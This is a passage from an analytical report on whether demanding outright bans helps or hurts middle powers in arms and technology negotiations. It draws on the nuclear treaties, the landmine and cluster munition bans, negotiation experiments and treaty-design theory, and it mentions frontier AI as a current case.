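# Whether Demanding a Ban Strengthens or Weakens Middle Powers in Technology Negotiations

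## Middle powers, bans and bargaining strength

On 21 November 2026, a United Nations conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, ended with an agreement to keep talking for two more years. Most of the states there wanted to start negotiating a treaty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A few did not, chiefly Russia and the United States, and the conference's rules let any one state block a decision.

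States that lack the most powerful version of a technology sometimes open negotiations by demanding that everyone give it up, as non-nuclear states have done with nuclear weapons since the 1950s. Diplomats have argued for decades about whether this helps them. Some diplomats and scholars think the demand gives these states influence they would otherwise lack, because it creates stigma, the damage to a state's reputation from having or using a weapon that many states call unacceptable. Others think it reduces their influence, because the states that own the technology stop listening and negotiate the real agreement elsewhere. A third view is that the result depends on what each side gets if the talks fail, where they meet, and whether the states making the demand will trade it for something smaller. Campaigners now urge governments to make the same demand about frontier AI, the most capable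 general-purpose AI models at a given time, and superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability across most tasks.

### Who counts as a middle power

This report defines a middle power by capability, as a state with real diplomatic, economic or technical weight that cannot impose an outcome on the great powers. In *The Middle Power Moment*, Patrick (2026) borrows a similar definition from the former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans, who holds that middle powers cannot impose their preferences on the world but, unlike minor powers, have enough diplomatic skill and other resources to be influential in particular fields. Patrick adds that, in principle, most members of the G20 group of large economies would qualify, excluding the United States and China.

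Scholars have more often defined middle powers by how they behave. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, trace the term to Canadian officials, who put it forward during the negotiations that created the United Nations because Canada wanted a larger say in the new body. From the late 1960s researchers tried ranking states by size and wealth. In 1993 Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal proposed what became the most popular approach, identifying middle powers by their diplomacy. Jordaan (2003), in *The Concept of a Middle Power in International Relations*, sums up this diplomacy as seeking multilateral solutions, advocating compromise and generally being part of the solution.

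Both definitions have problems. Robertson and Carr point out that Canada and Australia usually rank between eighth and fifteenth among 195 states, well above the middle, while Brazil and Iran, whose economies are of roughly similar size, are rarely called middle powers. The behavioural definition is circular, a problem Jordaan reports from the scholar David Black. Scholars select states for their foreign policy, find that they resemble one another, and then use the resemblance to explain that policy.

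The behavioural definition has a worse fault when the question is about bans, because it settles the answer in advance. If willingness to compromise is part of being a middle power, a state stops being one when it insists on prohibition, and nobody can ask whether insisting helps middle powers. Jordaan's version also excludes India because it is a non-Western nuclear power, although India is the best-known objector in the history of the test-ban talks. *Middle powers and the behavioural model* proposes repairing the definition by requiring that a middle power be able to secure the outcomes it prefers. This would create the opposite bias, because states whose demands failed would drop out of the sample and demanding a ban would look like a successful strategy.

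The evidence has also weakened the behavioural definition's picture of middle powers as good international citizens. Higgott (2026), one of its three originators, now calls it overstated from the start and out of date, and describes states that hedge between Washington and Beijing issue by issue. Desrosiers and Cheeseman (2026), in *The Rise of Authoritarian Middle Powers*, add that many states of this size, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, are authoritarian and more likely to weaken international norms than to defend them. Robertson and Carr would retire the term "middle power". Politicians are moving in the opposite direction. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), called on middle powers to work together against great-power rivalry. Ten months later, the Lowy Institute's *Making the "middle power moment" matter* reported that, according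 to the institute's own power index, the moment "remains largely rhetorical".

The capability definition avoids most of these problems because it does not imply that middle powers are virtuous or agree with one another. Its boundaries are unclear, however, and Patrick concedes that no accepted threshold or list exists. States of different sizes also sponsor bans together. Brazil and Panama sponsored the same proposal before the Geneva conference, along with Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand. The relevant actor is therefore often a coalition in which a few middle powers bring smaller states with them. During the Cold War, the usual coalition on disarmament was the non-aligned states, which had joined neither bloc and often negotiated together.

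### The treaties that supply the evidence

Three nuclear treaties and one convention on conventional weapons provide most of the record.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2020). It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, commits them to pursue disarmament, and bars every other member from acquiring nuclear weapons. The treaty has 190 members, or 191 with North Korea, whose status is unclear, while India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are outside it (Arms Control Association, *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*).

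The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear test explosions, including underground ones. More than 180 states have signed it, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have not, and the treaty is still not binding on any state.

On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 2018). *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (Democracy Now!, 2026) reported that 101 countries had joined or were joining by December 2026. They included none of the nine nuclear-armed states and none of America's umbrella states, which have no nuclear weapons and rely on Washington's promise of nuclear protection.

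The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework to which members can add protocols on particular weapons. It has five so far, including one on incendiary weapons and one on blinding lasers. Its 128 members include the United States, Russia and China, and the talks on autonomous weapons take place under it.

### Four things a "ban" can mean

A ban-first demand, which critics call maximalist, is an opening demand to prohibit a technology or activity outright. The alternative, a step-by-step approach, is to seek partial limits first and pursue prohibition later or not at all. The word "ban" covers very different requests, and much of the disagreement over whether ban-first demands work comes from treating those requests as the same.

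A ban on possession requires the most of possessor states, those that already have the restricted technology, because they must dismantle something they paid for and plan their defence around. The TPNW is a ban of this kind. Drafters can also write a possession ban that requires very little of possessors. The NPT comes close, since it prohibits every party except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from having nuclear weapons.

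A ban on an activity leaves existing stocks in place. The CTBT prohibits nuclear explosions but lets states keep their warheads, so the same rule burdens states differently depending on how much they have already tested. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests and India had carried out one. The treaty would have left the United States with a proven arsenal and extensive test data, and India with neither.

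Some bans cover only certain types of a weapon. The CCW's 1995 protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not other military lasers. In the autonomous weapons talks, many states favour a two-tier approach that would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest. States that possess a weapon can accept a partial ban if it permits the systems they care about, so negotiations shift from whether to have a ban to which systems it should cover.

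A pause stops an activity for a time or until some condition is met. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Because a pause is reversible, it is easier to accept than a ban but also worth less to the other side. Its effect depends almost entirely on who decides when it ends. "Stop for six months" and "stop until it is safe" are both called pauses, but the second may be as hard to accept as a ban if the objectors judge safety. Calls to pause frontier AI development and calls to prohibit superintelligence differ in the same ways.

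### Leverage, and the rules that make or waste it

Leverage is the ability to change what another party does or signs, because of what one can give, withhold or do without. A middle power might give its signature or access to its market, or withhold uranium or the legitimacy a treaty gains when every country joins. What it can do without depends on its fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. A party with a better fallback has to concede less. Possessor states usually have a comfortable fallback in talks about a ban, because they keep the technology if the talks fail. The ban's sponsors are left with the situation they wanted to change.

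How much of this a state can use depends on the forum where it negotiates, since each forum has its own membership and voting rule. Under a consensus rule any participant can block a decision, but a veto can only prevent a text, so it is much more useful to Russia than to Panama. Russia could accept having no text in Geneva, and the majority gave way phrase by phrase until even the word "negotiate" had been removed (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Brazil could also have blocked the final wording, but that would not have produced a treaty. Consensus helps the sponsors of a ban only when the possessors badly want a text of their own, as in the NPT talks, where both superpowers wanted other states to renounce the bomb and therefore needed their signatures.

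Majority voting removes the veto, so in 2017 the TPNW's supporters could adopt their text at a United Nations conference even though the nuclear-armed states stayed away. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so sponsors can get the wording they want without placing any obligation on the states it targets. One of the main disagreements between supporters and critics of ban-first demands is whether such a text still has an effect, through stigma or by other routes.

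The rule on entry into force, the point at which a treaty binds its parties, can let a state that lost the vote still block the treaty. The TPNW needed ratification by any fifty states. It reached that number on 24 October 2020, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, and took effect ninety days later. Opponents could not delay it by refusing to ratify. The CTBT takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, so a single holdout among them can block it for as long as it refuses.

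Even a holdout that can block a treaty may gain less bargaining strength than it appears to. A state whose ratification the CTBT requires can keep the treaty from entering into force by refusing to ratify, but it cannot make the nuclear powers disarm. Blocking a treaty gives a state leverage only when others will make concessions to end the refusal, and the nuclear powers have little reason to do so if they are content to go on without the CTBT.

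### Four questions for every case

People who say that a demand for a ban worked usually point to the treaty text, while those who say it backfired usually point to the states that have the technology but did not join. Both can be right about the same treaty. Asking four questions of each case keeps these claims separate.

To see what the demand for a ban added to the text, one can compare the sponsors' opening proposals with the articles that states adopted, discounting whatever the possessors would have offered anyway. Small differences in wording matter, since a duty to pursue negotiations on disarmament is much weaker than a duty to disarm, and sponsors have sometimes counted the first as if it were the second.

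One measure of a ban is whose conduct it changed, as shown by tests that stopped, warheads sent to be dismantled, and purchases that governments cancelled. This includes the conduct of the sponsors, who may bind themselves more tightly than anyone else. A treaty whose members never meant to build the weapon could have a very strong text and still change almost no one's conduct.

One way to judge a demand for a ban is by whether its sponsors gained or lost access and standing. Access here means a place in the small group that does the drafting, the chair of a committee, supplies of fuel and equipment, or an invitation to the next round. The answer can depend on when one looks, because a state may face sanctions two years after a refusal and receive special treatment ten years after it.

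Comparing states that demanded a ban with states that asked for less in the same talks is the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison, since both groups faced the same opponents. If the moderate states gained no more than the ban's sponsors, it is hard to blame the sponsors' failure on their demand for a ban. But a moderate proposal can look reasonable because another state is asking for much more, and in that case the sponsors deserve some of the credit for the moderates' success.

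These four cases cannot establish a general rule. Historians and diplomats remember them because they ended in a famous treaty or quarrel, while demands that never reached a conference left little trace. Three of the four concern nuclear weapons, to which possessors are unusually attached. Those three are also not independent, because the NPT's division of the world into two classes shaped what states asked for in the CTBT and TPNW talks. Jordaan cites the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines as a case in which middle powers and campaign groups brought about a change that the leading power did not want, and including it would make the ban-first approach look more effective. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that demanding a ban always helps, or that it always backfires, and a close look at each case can show how a demand helped or hurt its sponsors.

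## The view that demanding a ban strengthens middle powers

The first argument for opening with a ban is that middle powers have little else to bargain with. *The Diplomacy of Resistance* (Ritchie and Egeland, 2018) explains the campaign for a nuclear ban as a response to its supporters' political weakness. The nuclear-armed states have much larger armed forces, and the five that the NPT recognises also hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Non-nuclear states cannot match that, but they can outvote the nuclear-armed states wherever every state has one vote, and they can try to change which weapons people regard as acceptable. The paper calls the ability to shape such beliefs "productive" power, a category it borrows from the political scientists Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall.

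On this view, the only kind of power weaker states have much of is the ability to change beliefs about what is acceptable, and a modest demand wastes it. A government that asks only for fewer warheads accepts, at least for now, that some countries may keep theirs, which is the belief it most needs to change. Asking for prohibition disputes that belief directly.

### Opening high

Supporters of opening with a demand for a ban expect it to work in diplomacy as a high asking price often does for a seller, by leading to a better final deal. Sponsors who first propose a total ban may end up with a partial one, whereas opening with a partial ban may get them only a statement of concern.

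Psychologists call an opening figure an anchor because later estimates tend to stay near it. In *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, published by HBS Working Knowledge, the negotiation researcher Adam Galinsky explains that anchors affect what people notice. A high list price drew estate agents' attention to a house's spacious rooms and away from its small yard, while a low figure led mechanics to notice a car's worn belts and overlook its low mileage. An opening demand for a ban might likewise lead delegates to consider a weapon's effects on civilians before its military value.

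The best-known evidence is *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001), which reports three experiments in which a buyer and a seller bargained over a price. In all three, whoever made the first offer got the better deal, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other negotiator focused on information that undercut the offer, such as their own target price or the first mover's options if the talks failed. In a Columbia Business School article, Galinsky also describes negotiators with little power compensating by making the first offer. This is the result ban advocates would most like to apply to diplomacy. Galinsky warns that going first works best for people who know what the item is worth to the market, to themselves and to the other side.

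An opening demand can also be too high. Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues (2012), in *Starting high and ending with nothing*, found in two experiments that extreme first offers offended the people who received them and made some walk away. Weak and strong negotiators were equally offended, but those who walked away were the weak ones. In the experiments in *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014), people who anchored high earned more, but their counterparts were less willing to deal with them again, and more of the talks ended without agreement.

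Disarmament conferences differ from haggling over a price in ways that mostly weaken the comparison. A possessor state keeps its weapon if the talks collapse, so it may not want a deal as a buyer and seller both do. Unlike a price, a ban on possession often has no obvious midpoint, although negotiators can create some by dividing a weapon into types. Delegates also arrive with instructions that their ministries have spent months writing around their own objectives, which is close to the mental exercise that removed the first-offer advantage in the laboratory. Strong governments have also walked out of talks or never attended, although the finding about who walks out suggests that they are less likely to leave when a weak state offends them.

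Governments that sponsor a ban can also repeat the demand in public for decades, reaching voters and officials who were not at the talks. Laboratory experiments do not test this advantage. They support only the claim that an ambitious opening demand helps when the other side wants an agreement and does not feel insulted. Whether a demand for a ban meets those conditions depends on the particular talks.

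### A rule simple enough to campaign on

Partial limits on weapons are often hard to explain. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened their rules on mines, letting armies scatter antipersonnel mines from aircraft or artillery only if at least nine in ten destroy themselves within 30 days and no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. The 1997 landmine treaty is easier for campaigners to explain because it forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines at all. It is also easier to police, because any antipersonnel mine that a member lays is a violation, while an observer applying the 1996 rules would need to know how reliably that model of mine destroys or deactivates itself.

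A single demand also helps hold a coalition together. Ritchie and Egeland describe the nuclear campaign as uniting groups with different grievances behind one treaty. A state that resents the NPT's two classes of members and a state that fears fallout from someone else's war can vote for the same prohibition without agreeing on anything else. They would have to agree on much more to draft a schedule of reductions.

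The two treaties that supporters cite most are narrower than their slogans, though. The landmine treaty covers mines that a victim sets off. It leaves out mines designed for vehicles and, as Arms Control Today's *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy* notes, weapons that a soldier detonates by command. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which are weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area, exempts some types with fewer than ten bombs if each bomb seeks a single target and can destroy itself. Drafters kept each ban simple by carefully choosing which weapons it covered, which is part of the reason armies could accept it.

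### Stigma as a cost on possessors

Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist who has written a history of the taboo on using nuclear weapons, sees the 2017 nuclear ban as a stigmatisation treaty more than a disarmament treaty (Tannenwald, in *The Humanitarian Initiative*). Its supporters expected it to make the weapons harder to justify, even though they doubted the nuclear powers would sign. At a panel reported by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Beatrice Fihn, a former head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, spoke of "peer pressure" among governments. She described the ban as part of a strategy "to constantly narrow down the room of maneuvering for states", and cited the earlier bans on landmines and cluster munitions as proof that this works over time.

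A ban is supposed to put pressure even on a state that never signs it. If the state's allies have joined, their soldiers cannot help it lay or fire the weapon. Its legislators may refuse to approve sales, and its manufacturers may decide that the business is not worth the trouble. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop producing them, blaming a political climate that made it hard to get export sales approved. The United States had not joined the cluster munition treaty, and no law required Textron to stop.

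Some governments feel this pressure more than others. A Carnegie Endowment (2017) essay on the proposed nuclear ban argued that North Korea was the most impervious to stigma and broadly liberal democracies the most susceptible, because campaigners there can appeal to values the public already holds. Stigma may therefore restrain the possessors who worry their neighbours least. Laura Considine, who has examined the logic of prohibition in the nuclear case, also reports a fear among critics that condemning possession could weaken the older norm against use. Supporters concede part of the difficulty. *Universalising the TPNW*, a plan for winning over more states, recommends a different approach for nuclear-armed states and their allies, in which campaigners try to force a public debate on the ethics and risks of the weapons.

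Stigma is also hard to measure. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the research project of the two campaigns, cites as evidence that Israel and Cambodia, which have not joined the cluster munition treaty, protested when they believed enemies had used such weapons against them. This is weak evidence, because a government can protest without giving anything up. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) lists Israel among the countries with signs of current production. What governments have given up is a better measure of stigma than their protests.

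### Acting without the holdouts

Once a majority has finished a treaty text, it can adopt it without the objectors, who must then decide whether to accept a treaty they did not write. Canada and Norway both used this method after the CCW produced less than they wanted.

The CCW's 1996 rules left most kinds of antipersonnel mine legal. That October Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return the following year to sign a complete ban. Austria wrote the draft. Delegations negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block it. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and more time to comply. The others refused to change the text, and the United States did not sign. In December 122 states signed the treaty, which took effect in March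 1999.

Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, whose unexploded bombs kill people for years. In November 2006 the CCW's members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on them. Three months later 46 states met in Oslo and promised to conclude a ban by the end of 2008. In Dublin, in May 2008, 107 states adopted the text. That December 94 states signed it, and it took effect in August 2010. During the Dublin talks the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, agreed to give up a type of cluster munition that Britain had wanted to keep. This is one of the clearest cases of a state that owned the weapon changing its position because of a deadline and a nearly finished text.

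These histories differ from the bargaining that the first-offer experiments imitate. After partial limits had disappointed them, Canada and Norway stopped negotiating with the largest military powers and wrote the rule with states that mostly agreed, rather than demanding a ban from those powers and then settling for something in between. The two treaties are therefore good evidence for the value of leaving a forum that a few objectors control, and people who want to take the autonomous weapons talks out of the CCW cite them for that reason. They provide very little evidence about whether a high opening demand moves a reluctant state that has the weapons.

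The United States later backed a weaker agreement in the CCW that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. In November 2011 about fifty states, most of them committed to the 2008 treaty, rejected it because they thought it would make newer cluster munitions respectable. Under the consensus rule, their opposition was enough to block it. Supporters took this as proof that a completed ban lets middle powers turn down a bad bargain. But as a result, the largest owners, which the 2008 treaty does not bind, escaped a limit they had been willing to accept.

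### What the two treaties changed

The landmine and cluster munition treaties have greatly changed their members' behaviour. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. According to DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation that clears mines, 42 members of the cluster munition treaty have destroyed 1.49 million of the weapons, containing 179 million small bombs, and no declared stockpiles remain. Human Rights Watch reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member since 2008. Some of these governments gave up weapons they had valued. Britain had fired cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, and Germany and France had held large stocks.

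Landmine production also shrank. Amnesty International USA counted 41 countries that had stopped making landmines, out of more than 50 that once did. By 2025, twelve countries were developing, producing or acquiring antipersonnel mines, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from the American Quaker lobbying group FCNL.

Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigned for the ban, says yearly antipersonnel mine casualties have fallen by more than 75 per cent since their peak in the late 1990s. More recently the numbers have risen. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported 6,929 casualties in 2025, though that figure includes people hurt by other unexploded ordnance and is not directly comparable with the earlier one. Just over half occurred in Myanmar and Syria, which are outside the treaty. Clearance work, better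 medical care and the end of particular wars all affect such totals, and nobody can say how much of the earlier fall the treaty caused.

The favorite example of those who support the stigma argument is the United States, which never joined the landmine treaty but for years behaved much like a member. According to Amnesty, it stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and producing them in 1997. Just Security reports that in the more than two decades after 1991, American forces used only one such munition, in Afghanistan in 2002. At a 2014 conference of the treaty's members in Mozambique, an American delegation announced that the United States would no longer make or buy mines that breach the treaty, though DVIDS, the military's news service, reported that Korea remained an exception. In June 2022, after a change of policy under President Trump, the Biden administration announced similar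 limits at another members' meeting, and Arms Control Today quotes Norway's delegation welcoming them. The United States was telling members of a treaty it had rejected that it was moving closer to compliance, as Fihn would predict.

The dates fit less well, because American forces last used antipersonnel mines on any scale in 1991 and exports stopped in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The treaty therefore cannot have contributed to the export decision, though campaigning may have. The restraint was also easy to undo. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* describes how the first Trump administration allowed production and use again in 2020. Biden restored the limits, then agreed in late 2024 to send mines to Ukraine. In a memorandum of 2 December 2025, the Department of War (2025) removed geographic limits on landmine use and allowed field commanders to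 approve it.

The same memorandum keeps the American promise not to use mines that lack a self-destruct mechanism and a back-up that disables them, and it requires all activated mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. Those limits go further than the CCW's 1996 rules in some respects, but they are of the same kind, and the United States had accepted the 1996 rules as binding. The American restraint that survived a hostile administration therefore resembles the partial limits more than the ban, which counts in favour of the step-by-step approach. The ban may have made partial limits look like the least a respectable army could do, but the American policy documents don't show whether it did.

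### The withdrawals since 2025

Most of the heaviest users of cluster munitions never joined the treaty that bans them. Human Rights Watch reports that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all non-members, used these weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Since 2025 the problem has spread to members.

Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munition treaty on 6 March 2025 (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings*, 2025). It had never used or stored the weapons but said it needed the option because of regional threats. Common Dreams reported that at least 47 countries condemned the decision. That summer, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament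 treaty. All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and have now left.

Ukraine could not follow them, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is fighting a war. It declared instead that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not allow either, and researchers for the campaign found that it had been using mines. Finland, which destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, is preparing to make them again (Militarnyi, *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million*, 2026). *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) links the plan to Russia's military build-up along NATO's northern flank.

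The members' response was mostly verbal. At their meeting in December 2025 they expressed "regret" and rejected Ukraine's suspension. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the final report was too weak. Espen Barth Eide, Norway's foreign minister, told Reuters that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring groups elsewhere to use mines "because it reduces the stigma". Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, so the border alone does not explain the exits.

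Supporters can fairly point out that 162 states still belong to the treaty, and that Lebanon joined recently despite not being at peace. The states that left also followed the legal procedure and gave notice, which suggests that they took the rule seriously. Still, the exits hurt the stigma argument more than continued use by Russia or Myanmar does, because Estonia, Finland and the others are liberal democracies, the kind of state that the Carnegie essay expected to be most sensitive to stigma. They had signed and obeyed the treaty, but left within a few years of deciding that they might need the weapon.

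### Whether these weapons were easy cases

Critics reply to both examples that the great powers gave up little because these weapons mattered little to them. This is largely true of landmines. The US Joint Chiefs still called mines "a valuable tool" in 2014, but American forces had fought several wars since 1991 almost without them. The treaty also left out anti-vehicle mines and remotely triggered explosives, which armies could use for much of the same purpose. Finland and the Baltic states face a different military problem, a possible ground invasion by a larger neighbour, and they valued the weapon more than the treaty.

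Cluster munitions were a harder case because they were still in active service when states met in Dublin to ban them. The United States and Britain had used them in Iraq in 2003, and Israel had used them in Lebanon in 2006. Britain, France and Germany gave theirs up while the United States, their main ally, kept its own. But Poland and Romania, which also belong to NATO, stayed outside the treaty, and Human Rights Watch lists both among the countries with signs of current production. The ban has 112 members, compared with 162 for the landmine ban, and resistance outside it has grown. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) adds that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make them for the United States, nine years after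 Textron left the business.

Demanding a ban first has therefore worked best with weapons that armies can replace, and less well as the weapon becomes more useful to the states asked to give it up. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Tannenwald writes that the hardest task for supporters of a nuclear ban is to stop the weapons from working as a currency of power. Canada and Norway did not face this problem when they pushed for bans on landmines and cluster munitions, because no government owed its rank in the world to those weapons.

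## The view that demanding a ban weakens middle powers

Umbrella states made the main case against the nuclear ban. They argued that only nuclear-armed governments can dismantle warheads, so a treaty those governments ignore will not remove any. No nuclear-armed state attended the 2016 United Nations working group on nuclear disarmament in Geneva. The group's report, the UN General Assembly's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016), records several participants' argument that any proposal must take account of international tensions and the role of nuclear weapons in military planning. Otherwise, they thought, the states that have the weapons or rely on them would never join.

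That argument makes demanding a ban look useless. Sceptics go further and argue that the demand leaves its sponsors worse off than a modest proposal would have.

### What sponsors may lose

Negotiators often settle the most important points after they have agreed on a general aim. For decades governments have discussed a treaty to end production of fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Pakistan wants it to cover existing stocks, while nuclear powers with large stocks want it to cover only future production. A government that has dismissed such a treaty as a distraction from abolition has little say in that dispute. Some analysts apply the same reasoning to AI and advise middle powers to work with the United States. In negotiations over nuclear arsenals, though, middle powers may have had no role to lose. The United States and Russia negotiated New START,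 the 2010 treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, without giving their allies a vote.

Sponsors of a ban who refuse to compromise can also lose a weaker limit that other states would have accepted. Sceptics can point to 2011, when objections from about fifty states stopped the CCW from adopting a ban on cluster munitions made before 1980. The loss may have been small, since those weapons were already more than thirty years old and armies might soon have scrapped them anyway.

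A ban can put a state's alliance with a powerful country at risk. From 1985 New Zealand refused entry to ships that might carry nuclear weapons. The United States would not disclose which of its ships did, and in 1986 it suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. Most states that rely on American nuclear protection have more dangerous neighbours than New Zealand. In 2016 the United States pressed its NATO allies to vote against talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. But New Zealand kept its policy and gradually repaired its relationship with the United States, and an American warship visited again in 2016.

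A campaign for a ban may also divide the states that want change. In the 2016 working group, some participants wanted an immediate prohibition, with the details of destroying warheads left for later, while others wanted a single convention with a timetable for elimination. Some supported a framework agreement with protocols added over time. Twenty-four states, most of them American allies, thought it too early for any of these. When Australia asked for a vote on the draft report, the majority responded by turning a sentence that noted support for talks on a ban into a recommendation by the group itself. The group then adopted the report by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. Because the forum allowed majority voting, the split hurt the cautious states more than the ban's sponsors.

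It was also not permanent. *Stepping up efforts* (2024), a Stockholm Initiative paper on making the NPT's review meetings succeed, came from fourteen states, including Germany, Japan and Canada, but also Kazakhstan, which has joined the nuclear ban.

### The law of the least ambitious programme

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal gave sceptics their best-known theory in a 1980 book on fisheries. Hovi and Sprinz (2006) set out the theory's assumptions in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*: decisions need everyone's consent, governments act on the consequences they expect, and each cares only about its own gains and losses. If the parties also judge a proposal purely on its merits, with no side deals, the result will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party", even if others propose more.

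Underdal later narrowed the law to pivotal parties, those without which an agreement cannot work. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which took effect although the United States had rejected it. Whether a possessor state is pivotal depends on the treaty's purpose. Canada did not need U.S. participation to write a landmine ban that would govern Canada's allies, but a treaty to reduce the number of nuclear warheads needs the states that own them.

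The law supports the sceptics less than it first appears to. If the least willing state fixes the outcome, it makes no difference whether a government opens by demanding a ban or a small step. To show that demanding a ban did harm, sceptics need evidence of one of the losses described above, such as a broken alliance or a refused concession. The law also allows for persuasion, payment and pressure to move the least willing state. In the 1980s Britain was the European Community member least willing to limit pollution from large power plants. Other members compensated the states that had sided with Britain until it stood alone, and it gave way.

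Hovi and Sprinz also show that voting on the strongest proposal first can produce a weaker treaty, which bears directly on opening with a ban. Suppose two governments must agree on a treaty. The ambitious one prefers a strong treaty and the cautious one a weak treaty, but both prefer either treaty to none. If they vote on the strong treaty first, the cautious government vetoes it, knowing that the ambitious one will accept the weak treaty next. If they vote on the weak treaty first, the ambitious government can veto it and get the strong one. This result holds only when the cautious government prefers the strong treaty to none, which might be true of a ban on a few types of weapon but is hardly true of nuclear disarmament.

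### How much a treaty demands and how many join

Sceptics also object that a ban binds only states that never had the technology. This objection rests on a supposed trade-off between a treaty's depth and the size of its membership. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define depth as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that governments usually obey treaties even when nobody enforces them, and they argue that governments mostly sign treaties that require little. They compare these scholars to a school official who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after losing most of their rehearsals, but overlooks that the orchestras now play easier music.

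Deeper treaties are harder to sustain because states gain more by cheating on them. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty cutting tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each country would punish cheating for two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Abolishing a weapon would be a far deeper commitment, since a state that secretly kept a few could threaten all the others.

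Downs and colleagues suggest that a trade-off between depth and membership may explain why treaties with many members tend to be shallow, but on whether states really face that trade-off they write, "We do not know." They also mention it as a possible reason to keep reluctant states out, which would favour a small group of committed states writing its own strict rules.

An invented example shows why sceptics think a full ban can achieve less than a weaker treaty when the reluctant states own the weapons. Suppose four of 20 states have 100 weapons each and the other sixteen have none. Eight of the sixteen join a full ban. Eighteen states, including all four possessors, join a treaty that requires each member to halve its stock. Multiplying members by strictness (1 for the ban, 0.5 for the half-limit) gives the treaties similar scores of 8 and 9, but the ban removes no weapons and the half-limit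 removes 200 of the 400.

Suppose next that the ban creates enough stigma for the possessors to cut their stocks without joining. If they cut by a tenth, the ban removes 40 weapons, far fewer than the other treaty's 200. If they cut by half, the two treaties tie, and with any larger cut the ban removes more.

This comparison assumes that the possessors would sign the half-limit. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the half-limit would remove 20 weapons on average, half as many as a ban that led possessors to cut by a tenth. Much of the disagreement between campaigners and umbrella states is about how far possessors would cut in response to a treaty they reject, and how likely they are to accept a modest one.

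Research on other kinds of treaty gives the sceptics partial support. Finus and Maus, in *Modesty May Pay*, use a mathematical model to show that modest pollution targets can attract more members and achieve more in total. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, which fits a trade-off between depth and participation. But monitoring and enforcement provisions did not deter countries, and treaties that offered financial or technical help attracted more of them. A ban on possession is about as specific as an obligation can be, and the nuclear ban offers possessors no payment for joining. However, the study covers only treaties that governments concluded, and its count of ratifications doesn't show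 whether the countries that mattered most had joined.

### Treaties with different duties for different states

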